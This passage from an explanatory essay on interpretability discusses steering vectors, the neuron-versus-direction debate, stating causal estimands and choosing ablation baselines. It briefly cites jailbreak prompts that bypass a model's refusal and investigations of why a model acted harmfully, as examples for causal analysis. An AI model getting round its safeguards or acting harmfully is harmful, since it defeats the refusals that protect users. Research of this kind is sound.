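*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) also challenges the idea that directions always stand for concepts. Hewitt trained a single steering vector, a list of numbers added to an activation to change a model's behaviour, which steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but steered towards an unrelated third task when added together. If directions always stood for concepts, a longer vector should mean more of the same concept, and the sum of two vectors should mean both concepts.

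Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely, so they don't show that the directions the model ordinarily uses behave this way. But they do undermine the common inference that if adding a vector at one strength makes a model talk about bridges, the vector's direction means "bridge" at every strength. The toy network that outputs an error message for very long activations is a simpler counterexample.

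The argument for neurons also has critics. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. It also quotes an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90% estimate depends on where one draws the line between one function and two. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

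Tigges's team switched off weak neurons in only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in prediction error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model has to keep for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons in total that it still needs about twenty times as many per token. An explanation that lists every neuron involved would therefore be much longer for the largest model, even if each neuron were perfectly clear.

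Steering experiments can't settle the dispute. Shone and Dunlap found that the vectors that neurons write steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. If both kinds of unit can change the output equally well, their ability to do so is no reason to prefer one kind over the other.

Neurons have one clear advantage as causes: the network computes their values in every run. But a single neuron isn't necessarily the best cause to cite. The toy network's answer depends on a combination of two neurons, and something similar may be true of facts in language models. If changing a fact takes many neurons, each one contributes something, and later layers may respond mainly to the sum of their contributions. In that case, the neurons produce the output, but the direction of their sum is the more proportional cause to cite. The two camps could both be right, but about different effects.

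### Stating which causal quantity an experiment estimates

Joshi and colleagues think many of these problems come from vague claims. "This feature causes refusal" could mean several things, and each needs different evidence. They recommend that researchers state the exact quantity they want to estimate, which statisticians call an *estimand*, the interventions they mean, and the rival explanations their evidence can't rule out. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, including a case where a user bypasses the model's safeguards with a "jailbreak" prompt.

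| Question | How to answer it | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do the activations in this layer predict refusal? | Compare prompts that the model refuses with prompts that it answers | Whether the model uses this information to refuse |
| Can changing the activations produce a refusal? | Overwrite them on a set of prompts | Whether this is *the* mechanism of refusal, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
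| What change would have made the model refuse this jailbreak prompt? | Find a change that leads to refusal in this run | Whether the same change works on other prompts |

The choice of interventions also limits what researchers can learn. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetic. The filings look and weigh the same, and can be told apart only with a magnet. Data impose the same limit when two things, such as bridges and rivers, always appear together. Some methods can provably recover separate features for concepts such as sentiment and topic, but only if the data include cases where one varies without the other.

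Probes, steering vectors and interpreted concepts have all been useful without proof that they pick out unique causes, so one could object that such precision is unnecessary. Joshi and colleagues reply that a method that works on one set of prompts often fails on another, and that stating the assumptions helps predict when its success will carry over.

The distinction between an average and a single run matters most when something has gone wrong. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its earlier focus on breaking networks down into components and was working more on immediate safety problems, including investigations of why a model did something harmful. Such an investigation is about one run, so an average over many prompts may not explain what happened.

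In the toy network with features f and k, a feature's average effect can differ greatly from its effect on a single passage. Suppose that removing f changes the answer from "yes" to "no" for 60 out of 100 bridge passages, and that k keeps it at "yes" for the other 40. Removing f then has a large average effect but no effect on Tuesday's passage, which is one of the 40.

Joshi and colleagues consider claims about single cases largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Such claims are easier to test in networks than in patients, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same weights and change only the feature. It is harder to decide what would count as the feature's absence. Mueller points out that researchers may set a unit's value to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value for another input, and that zero is generally hard to justify unless it is the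 unit's normal value, as it is for autoencoder units.

In the original toy network, without k, setting f to 0 on Tuesday's passage changes the answer to "no". But if enough passages mention bridges that f averages 3.2, setting f to that average leaves the answer at "yes". Both experiments are correct. The answer was "yes" because f was 5 rather than 0, but not because f was 5 rather than 3.2.
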